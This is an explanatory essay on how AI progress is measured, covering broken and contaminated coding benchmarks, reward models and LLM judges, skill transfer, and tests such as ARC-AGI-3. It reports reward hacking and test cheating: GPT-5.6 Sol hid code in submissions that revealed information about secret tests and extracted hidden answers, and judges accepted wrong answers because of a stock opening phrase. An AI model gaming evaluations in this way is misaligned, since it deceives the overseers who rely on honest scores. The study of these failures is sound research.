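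OpenAI also found errors that raised the models' scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, a hidden test required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model recalled it in its written reasoning from the release notes of a later version. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce parts of some original human solutions. This problem is called contamination, which means that the training data contained test questions or close copies of them.

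OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks, then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the test's 731 public tasks broken, while software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI concluded that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post by someone who independently audited the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This category is narrower than OpenAI's, because broken tasks can also include ones that are too easy to pass.

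The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with the top score passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved all the others. Some of those passes probably came from tests that incomplete fixes could pass, which the engineers named as the main flaw in 9.4% of the tasks. Others may have come from copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' saved histories.

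### Scoring work that has no answer key

Developers have several ways to produce a reward for work that no program can grade. All of them are open to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the work better.

The oldest of these methods for chatbots is the reward model, trained on people's choices between two responses. It learns to give each response a number, r, so that the difference between two numbers predicts the choice:

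P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives letter A a 2 and letter B a 1, it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability it gives to the choices people actually made. After training on enough comparisons, it can score new letters without further human judgments.

The language model then practises against this score. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write down the usual objective for tasks with an automatic verifier, and the same form works with a reward model:

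maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the request, y is the response and r(x, y) is its reward. π stands for the probabilities that the model in training gives to possible responses, and π_ref for those of a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref. The training program calculates it by averaging ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the new model's responses, so a response that has become 20 times as likely contributes ln 20, or about 3. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence. With β at 0.1, the penalty for that response is 0.3, and the change is worthwhile only if it adds more than 0.3 in reward.

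The penalty on large changes is needed because the reward model's predictions are only reliable for responses like those people compared. Suppose raters liked condolence letters that recalled a specific memory of the dead person. The language model has no such memories, but it can invent them, and the reward model may score the inventions highly. The penalty slows this down, but it doesn't help if the raters themselves prefer a bad answer. Someone who can't check tax advice will tend to choose the version that sounds confident, and a reward model that predicts this perfectly will train the language model to sound confident.

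Rubrics deal with part of that problem. A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with points attached, that a person or another model applies to each answer. A rubric for business plans might give three points for a sourced market estimate and four for a monthly cash forecast, and deduct three if the costs don't add up. Each item is easier to judge than the whole plan, and an expert has to write the list only once, however many plans are scored. But a model can learn to include everything on the list in a plan for a product nobody wants. The expert also has to know in advance what a good plan contains, which is easier for routine plans than for original ones.

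People are slow at applying a rubric thousands of times, so developers often use a language model as the judge. These judges can be easy to fool. Cai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models such as GPT-4o accepted 35% to 66.8% of incorrect answers that opened with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step". Simple rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers instead. In one mathematics dataset, more than 38% of the answers that such a checker had marked wrong were right, and had often been rejected because they expressed the result in a different form.

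Whether such errors ruin training depends on whether the model can cause them. Suppose a judge randomly accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so the model learns more slowly but still in the right direction. Cai and colleagues use this reasoning to correct for the errors. In their experiments with small models on mathematics problems, the corrections recovered almost all the lost performance.

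Suppose an opening phrase raises the judge's acceptance of wrong answers from 10% to 60%. Adding the phrase to a wrong answer then raises its average reward by 0.5. To gain as much by being right more often, the model would have to raise its chance of being right by 71 percentage points, since each point adds only 0.007. Once the model has produced the phrase by chance a few times, training will reinforce it strongly. The judge's random mistakes mostly slow training, but the model can learn to trigger mistakes that depend on what it writes.

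Developers can also split a large task into parts and check those. In a business plan, a program can recompute the sums, and a model judge can compare each factual claim with its source. The most important part, predicting whether customers will buy the product, is the hardest to score. A model may also produce parts that each pass but don't fit together. SWE-bench shows that it matters a great deal how a task is divided. OpenAI explains that the benchmark's tasks came from long exchanges between people working on a project, and that a description and a set of tests taken from such an exchange don't always match.

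These methods can give almost anything a score, so the first premise is true only as a matter of degree. Models trained with current methods should improve fastest at work that a program can check, and more slowly where the score is an estimate. Past some point, more training against a flawed estimate will mainly make the model better at exploiting it. Developers can let a model improve further before that point by improving the score.

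### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of cheating

Cheating has already made METR's 50% time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, hard to interpret. METR tried to estimate it for GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows as cheating. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

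METR normally counts attempts in which the model cheats as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. This probably understates the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do and pushes the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is so wide because few or no attempts remain for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

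METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Training on scores can encourage this behaviour, because an attempt that passes by exploiting a bug earns the same reward as an honest solution. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Models other than GPT-5.6 Sol also cheat. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* quotes a July report in which the UK's AI Security Institute said that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat.

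Depending on the choice of rule, the same runs could look like a standstill in AI progress or an enormous jump. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that by the strict count, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both Anthropic models. By the lenient count, its horizon is at least 24 times as long as the strict figure.

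## Whether skills learned on checkable tasks transfer

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, where practice on a task, such as doing sums, helps with new examples of it, from far transfer, where it helps with a different kind of task, such as checking a contract. The premise that skills learned on scored tasks carry over mainly to similar tasks is compatible with near transfer but not with extensive far transfer.

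### What game players carry over

MuZero, a training method DeepMind introduced in 2019, succeeded at many games without transferring skills between them. Networks trained with it played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level and set a record on a collection of 57 Atari video games, with no access to the rules when they planned ahead. Each game had its own network, which started from random weights and learned to turn a position into a list of numbers and predict from them what each possible move would lead to. The Go network could not apply what it learned to chess because it had no input for a chess position and no output for a chess move.

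Later work follows the same pattern. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a network design that improved play at both Go and Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board. The researchers trained a separate network for each game, so the design carried over because people reused it. Like AlphaGo, these systems are not evidence against far transfer either.

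Near transfer within one game is easier to test. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned mainly by playing itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies when looking ahead.

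The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, and a simple rule about passing stopped it. The next one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 visits, or steps of look-ahead, per move, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. At 10 million visits per move, which take more than an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

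Yet the adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from its games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a typical lost game, often until one move before the capture.

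KataGo's developer, David Wu, offers an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the follow-up research. Ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, and what the network learns from other fights between large groups doesn't transfer well enough to them. Rings also differ in size, interior space and how they interact with surrounding groups, so learning a single missing fact wouldn't fill the gap. A network can learn to handle some rings and still misjudge others that people find simple.

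Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games have started from ring positions. This soon made the original adversary nearly harmless, but the adversary became effective again after further training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suspected that relying on small patches caused the weakness.

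| Version of KataGo or similar program | Visits per move | Games won by the best ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, some training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows don't rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and more search generally helps KataGo. For example, the December 2023 network lost only 27% of games to the same attack at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*. The nine-round version could beat every earlier adversary it had trained against, but it lost to new ones whose rings look only slightly different to a person. Since the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect the problem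 is self-play itself, in which a program plays only against itself.

They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo would give away two stones for no reason, and an adversary that exploited this won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Wu's best guess is that the network generalised too much. The shape is harmless in nearly all games, but the network's predictions missed the rare case where a rule against repeating positions makes it fatal.

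Ju and colleagues' mixed network lowered what they call the attack probability from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 games that Wang's team supplied, and the defences above also worked well against old attacks. KataGo's *Extra Networks* mentions that training to fix blind spots continued through 2025.

KataGo is still strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a head start of two free stones, which The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes as better than many experts had predicted. By contrast, an expert using the ring trick could give KataGo a head start and still win, although the versions and settings differ.

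KataGo has weaknesses even within Go, which is a failure of near transfer and fits Marcus's idea of a training space. But comparing it with people is a bit unfair. The ring adversary used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training, all of it to find the mistakes of one opponent that couldn't learn between games. A person who lost a ring this way would be careful in the next game. Nobody seems to have used the trick in the three years that enthusiasts had been playing KataGo. A network trained only on its own games is also a poor guide to one first trained on a large part of the world's writing.

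### From mathematics to conversation and back

A language model uses one network for every task, so researchers can look for far transfer directly. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a well-controlled test of this in *Where and What to Reward?*. They began with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that has been pre-trained but not yet trained as a chatbot. Every run used the same learning algorithm and made 15 passes through 5,000 prompts, so only the prompts and the reward varied.

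The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from several subjects (mostly scientific) or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier with access to the correct answer or a reward model without it. Chat requests have no answer key, so only the reward model could score them. The table gives the main results in per cent.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
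|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Several subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Several subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
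| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

MATH500 contains mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. In AlpacaEval, another language model compares the tested model's answers to 805 open requests with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The score is the share of the tested model's answers rated better, corrected for length. Arena-Hard works similarly but uses an older version of GPT-4 for comparison.

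Far transfer happened. Mathematics training raised the programming score by 24 points, although the mathematics prompts contained almost no programming. Chat training raised the MATH500 score as much as mathematics training did, within the noise, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. The strict form of the premise is therefore wrong, at least for this model.

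But transfer to conversation was only partial. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points, while training on chat with a reward model raised it by 56.9. More checkable questions didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained with a verifier on about 46 times as many prompts from several subjects, scored 30.3. Longer training on the same mathematics also did little. The score rose from 27.2 after five passes to 29.9 after fifteen, while the chat run's score rose from 42.4 to 61.2.

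On mathematics prompts, switching from the verifier to the reward model raised the AlpacaEval score by only 4.4 points, presumably because two correct solutions to a competition problem don't differ much in ways readers care about. On the broader questions, the same switch raised it by 12.7 points. A verifier gives no credit for a clearer explanation of the right answer, so it doesn't train the model to write one.

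Another possible explanation for the gains is that the starting model could already do much of this but presented its answers badly. Yin and colleagues checked this for MATH500 and found that only 1.8% of answers were wrongly formatted at the start, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%. That is decent evidence of better reasoning in mathematics. Formatting is harder to rule out as the explanation for gains on the other benchmarks. The HumanEval score had dropped to 7.3% after one pass through the mathematics prompts, but four passes later it was 81.1%. The model can't plausibly have forgotten how to program and then relearned it from mathematics problems, and Yin and colleagues say that the early scores mostly reflect how quickly each run learned the response format.

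A similar effect probably inflates the apparent transfer to conversation. On Arena-Hard, a quarter of the starting model's answers ran on until they hit the limit of 4,096 tokens (pieces of text), compared with 3.2% after mathematics training. Learning to finish an answer helps with every kind of request, but it is not an improvement in judgement.

A repeat of the experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model that could already answer requests, is therefore more informative. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 23.3, while training on chat with a reward model raised it to 35.1. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 1.2 points from mathematics and 19.9 from chat. Once a model can answer requests, training on mathematics seems to improve its conversation very little. However, this model's gains in mathematics were also small, so it may simply have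 been harder to improve.

Training on checkable tasks can even harm a model's conversation skills if it comes last. When the chat-trained Qwen model was then trained on mathematics, its MATH500 score rose by about a point and its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. With the order reversed, the model ended with 83.2 on MATH500 and 48.8 on AlpacaEval. Arena-Hard stayed near 80 in both cases, so the two conversation tests differ on how much damage the order does.

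All the conversation scores come from a model acting as judge. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the mathematics run's AlpacaEval score was 8.9 instead of 29.9, and the chat run's was 21.9 instead of 61.2. The order stayed the same, and it also held after a correction for length and formatting, but the size of the gap clearly depends on the judge. The judges and the reward model may also favor qualities in a reply that people don't. High scores for single replies to requests such as travel tips also don't show that a model can make a decision like whether to close a factory.

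The largest model in the study had 8 billion weights, and none of the models wrote out long reasoning before answering, as stronger models do. Amodei's claim that broad training produces general skill is about far bigger models and many more kinds of task. The broader verifier run beat the mathematics run by 5 points on AlpacaEval, which slightly supports his claim.

### New ability or better odds

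If reinforcement learning only makes a model produce its existing solutions more often, then pre-training sets the limit on what can transfer. Researchers study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. For a problem with a chance p of success on each independent try, it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try, it succeeds at least once in eight tries about 15% of the time, and at least once in 256 tries 99.4% of the time. A model can therefore be capable of solving a problem that it fails on almost every single attempt.

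Suppose a model has that 2% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises the first to 80% but lowers the second to zero. The average chance of solving a problem rises from 2% to 40% on a single try, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries falls from 99.4% to 50%. Training has made the model far more useful but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, reported this pattern in real models. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with verifiers solved more problems than their base models on one try, but the base models solved more when given enough tries. They concluded that such training mostly makes the model favour solutions it could already find.

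One reply is that pass@k also counts lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would get a given problem right at least once in 256 tries about 23% of the time. When Wen and colleagues (2025) counted only attempts whose reasoning was also correct, the untrained models' advantage largely disappeared. Another reply is that the training had been too short and narrow. *ProRL* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and reported gains even on some puzzles that the starting model never solved, however many tries it had.

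The 2026 experiment by Yin and colleagues adds a little evidence for both sides. They pooled 90 problems from three years of AIME. With one try, the starting model solved 7.7% and the mathematics-trained one 14.3%. With 32 tries, they solved 33.3% and 38.9%, so training still helped, but the ratio between their scores fell from almost 2 to less than 1.2. On the 2026 contest alone, the starting model overtook the trained one at 32 tries, solving 36.7% against 30.0%, a difference of two problems out of 30. The crossover Yue described often took many more than 32 tries, so the pooled result doesn't refute it.

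The line between gaining a new ability and becoming more likely to succeed with an existing one is also less sharp than the dispute suggests. If a proof has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will finish about one proof in a thousand. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will finish about 35%. The model could already do every step, but anyone who used it before and after training would say it had learned to do proofs. AlphaGo Zero is an extreme case because it started with random play, which has some tiny chance of producing any brilliant game.

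Transfer depends more on which steps the training improves. Checking one's own work or trying another approach after a dead end would help with many more tasks than remembering a trick for a certain type of integral. Pass@k can't show which of these skills improved when both the training and the test are mathematics.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

Some people infer far transfer from correlations between scores on different benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025) found that one common factor accounts for much of the variation between models, so a model that is good at one test is usually good at the others. A second, smaller factor distinguished Anthropic's Claude models from the others. They were relatively strong at using software tools and relatively weak at mathematics and vision. An earlier analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks, by Burnell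 and colleagues (2023), found three factors rather than one.

A factor like this summarises a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The table has no column for consoling a friend or choosing which research question to pursue. The factor can predict a model's score on a new benchmark that resembles the old ones, but extending it to an unscored task assumes that performance on that task would follow the same pattern, which is the point in dispute.

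A common factor also doesn't show that practice on one task improves another, since much of it may reflect model size, as Kearns argued. Yin and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning that differ enormously in conversation but hardly at all in mathematics. The correlation between their MATH500 and AlpacaEval scores works out at about 0.08. Adding the untrained starting model, which was worse at both, raises it to about 0.75, which could mislead a reader into concluding that getting better at mathematics makes a model better at conversation.

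## Reasoning, recall and problems nobody has practised

A model's mathematics score can rise because the model reasons better or because it recalls more solutions, and the score alone doesn't show which. Reasoning is the ability to combine steps to reach a conclusion, whether or not anything inside the system resembles human thought.

A model that has seen 36 + 59 in its training data can recall 95, while a model that can reason about addition can also solve sums so long that nobody has written them down. Models can answer many questions by producing whatever usually follows similar text, but this fails when the usual continuation is wrong. In an old riddle, a surgeon says "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son", and the answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, chatbots often gave the same answer even when a user had changed the riddle to say that the surgeon was the boy's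 father.

Solving a problem and accurately describing how one solved it are different abilities. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, and a false one doesn't prove that the model failed to reason.

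Hard problems usually need recall as well as reasoning. A mathematician who finds a new proof, for example, remembers hundreds of old ones. Researchers can make recall less useful in a test, but they can't remove it.

### Skill and the practice that paid for it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet proposed that a test of intelligence should take account of how a system got its skill. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the tasks were from that experience. In simplified notation:

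intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are the knowledge built into a system before it starts learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far a task differs from what the system has already encountered. Chollet defined all these quantities using the lengths of computer programs, but *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) offers a looser version, which divides the speed of learning by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it required.

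Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 80 on a game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, but one needed 100 units of priors and experience and the other needed 10,000. The first has a measured intelligence of 80 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.4, and the second 0.004. If the second then practises on nearly every level the game could contain, no level is unfamiliar any more, so its generalisation difficulty and measured intelligence both fall towards zero. It still plays as well as ever. Chollet argued that unlimited practice can produce skill at any number of tasks in a system with almost no ability to generalise.

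Whether a system gained its skill through extensive practice matters for forecasts, because a system that did will fail where practice isn't available. It makes no difference to someone who only wants the game played well. Sutskever's first student, who spent 10,000 hours on contest problems, is a human example.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence can be reduced to it. Chollet's formula is also hard to apply to a language model, because people disagree about whether pre-training counts as experience or as a stand-in for the evolution and childhood that a person brings to a test. His tests avoid this problem by using puzzles that need only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that a closed shape has an inside.

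### Familiar problems with small changes

A simpler way to make recall less useful is to alter a known problem. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) did this with school word problems from the popular benchmark GSM8K. They turned 100 questions into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the test. A system that understood the problems should do about equally well on every version.

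Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and their scores varied from one version to the next, but the best models' scores hardly changed. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 95.2% on the original benchmark and averaged 94.9% on the new versions. Accuracy fell much further, by up to 65 points, when the researchers added a remark that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. For example, one problem mentioned that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and many models subtracted those five. Even o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, dropped 17.5 points with such remarks added. The researchers concluded that models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data instead of reasoning logically.

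In *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), Ivanova and colleagues replied that much of the variation between versions could be expected by chance. A model with a 90% chance of answering each of 100 independent questions correctly will typically score between about 83% and 97% across 50 tests. They also noted that the templates tended to produce larger numbers than the original questions, which makes the arithmetic harder. Their reply doesn't address the kiwi result, which is much like the one from the older reading test with irrelevant sentences. But school problems seldom include a number that the pupil should ignore, so the models had learned a habit of using every number, which usually works.

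In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, also at Apple, used puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 discs take 7 moves and 10 discs take 1,023. They compared models that write out long reasoning with versions that answer directly. Direct answers were as good or better on the easiest puzzles, long reasoning helped on harder ones, and beyond a certain size both kinds of model failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less, even though they had room to write more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

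The best-known reply, Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), listed Claude as a co-author. Lawsen later called it a joke and admitted that it contained mistakes, but some of its objections were sound. A 15-disc Tower of Hanoi needs 32,767 moves, more than the models could output. Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the models had scored zero for not solving them. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the work in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) using only solvable crossings, models handled more than 100 pairs of travellers. The models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, well within the output limit.

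The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 255 moves with eight discs and 1,023 with ten. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete the eight-disc puzzle in about 8% of attempts and the ten-disc puzzle almost never. Its score can therefore collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. These models lacked a reliable way to catch their own mistakes, which people do by using a pencil or looking at the pegs.

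Both Apple papers describe models that are now obsolete. The top models of 2026 still make some errors when problems are changed slightly, as their results on *Humanity's First Exam* show, but far fewer than a system relying mainly on memorised answers would make. Today's models also produce very long chains of exact steps when a program checks the steps, as the mathematical results of autumn 2026 show.

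### Games without instructions

Altered problems still resemble the originals, so Chollet built his tests from new problems. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Language models made little progress on it for five years, even as their scores on other tests rose sharply. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the breakthrough came when models began to reason at length before answering; making the pre-trained network larger had not been enough.

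The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, thinks that later success on ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor came partly from contamination. The test grids were private, but they resembled public ones closely enough that a developer could have a model generate similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. In Chollet's terms, this practice would lower the generalisation difficulty. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are colour codes used in ARC tasks, although the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor ARC. This is good evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC data, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from that training.

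ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games. The player sees a picture of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and gets no instructions, not even about how to win. The controls are at most five keys, an undo and a click on any cell, and nothing moves until the player acts.

A newcomer might press a key and see a block move, then press it again and see the block stop at a grey line. This suggests that the key steers the block and the grey line is a wall. If a new level appears when the block reaches a coloured patch, the newcomer has also found the goal. Later levels add rules and combine them with earlier ones. In one maze-like game, players first learn to get around, then have to deal with guards, and then with moving patrols.

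The score for each level compares the system's number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

A system that takes 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 25% for that level. An unfinished level scores zero, and a system can earn a little extra for beating the baseline. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 5. A system that finishes only the first three, taking twice the human number of actions on each, therefore gets 25% × (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 10%. Time spent reasoning between actions does not affect the score.

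The best score at release was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A system would get the same score by finishing only the first level, as efficiently as a person, in about one game in 13, so the score doesn't mean that Claude could win one game in 200. The claim that people solve 100% of the games means that some untrained people can solve each one. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Many of the testers failed at some of the games.

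Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* quotes Chollet as saying at the time that rapid improvement on the test would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the foundation defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The improvement took six months. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness, the software around the model that manages its prompts, tools and memory.

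| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra keeps only what it writes in its notes. The rest of its reasoning is lost after each turn, so it has to rebuild its understanding of the game from those notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to keep the hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compress long conversations so that they still fit in the model's input. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, which finished all six levels of one game. No leading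 model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. But the 99.9% seems more informative about whether a deep learning system can learn an unfamiliar game, because people also remember what they were thinking before their last move, and a test that erases those thoughts measures note-taking as well as learning.

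A harness can also supply the intelligence itself, as the foundation originally feared. Researchers at Duke University wrote a harness after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. The Provider Adapter contains no strategies for particular games, and Astra scored its 99.9% on 55 games that are not public.

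With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even a system able to win the games would need many more actions than people do. Astra wrote itself compact notes in an invented shorthand, recording where objects were and which moves to make next. The run with the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 a game, while the human testers earned about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra is more efficient than people in its use of experience within a game, but this measure leaves out the computing and everything the model learned beforehand.

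OpenAI's model may have trained on similar games. The foundation warned in March that a developer could train on artificial lookalikes, and outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data. The private games' rules overlap little with those of the public games, so preparing this way is harder than it was with the coloured grids, but still possible.

ARC Prize calls the result a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals that don't represent an open-ended world. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related objection that the whole series may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. For its next test, ARC Prize is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and self-improving AI systems.

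### Problems with no answer key

Even a new game has a solution that its designer knows, and so do the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, an exam from the research group Epoch AI that is about as hard as an exam can get. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems, some of which would take a specialist weeks, and each has an answer that a program can check. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) puts the best score at the launch in July 2025 at about 5%. OpenAI claims 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*, which matches 42 of the 43 problems in a version that Epoch had corrected in June. OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so contamination is a concern here too.

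Unsolved problems are a stricter test because there is no solution to leak. They are also harder as a group, since an exam contains only problems that somebody has solved. Astra had a nearly perfect score on the hardest exam available, but on a fixed budget it solved only two (3%) of a set of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős.

A more capable model that OpenAI has not released did much better with more computing. On 8 September OpenAI announced, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that this model had settled a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years. The question is one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The proof describes a fluid that starts smooth but breaks down in a finite time while a smooth force drives it. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says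 its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 copies of the system worked for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages.

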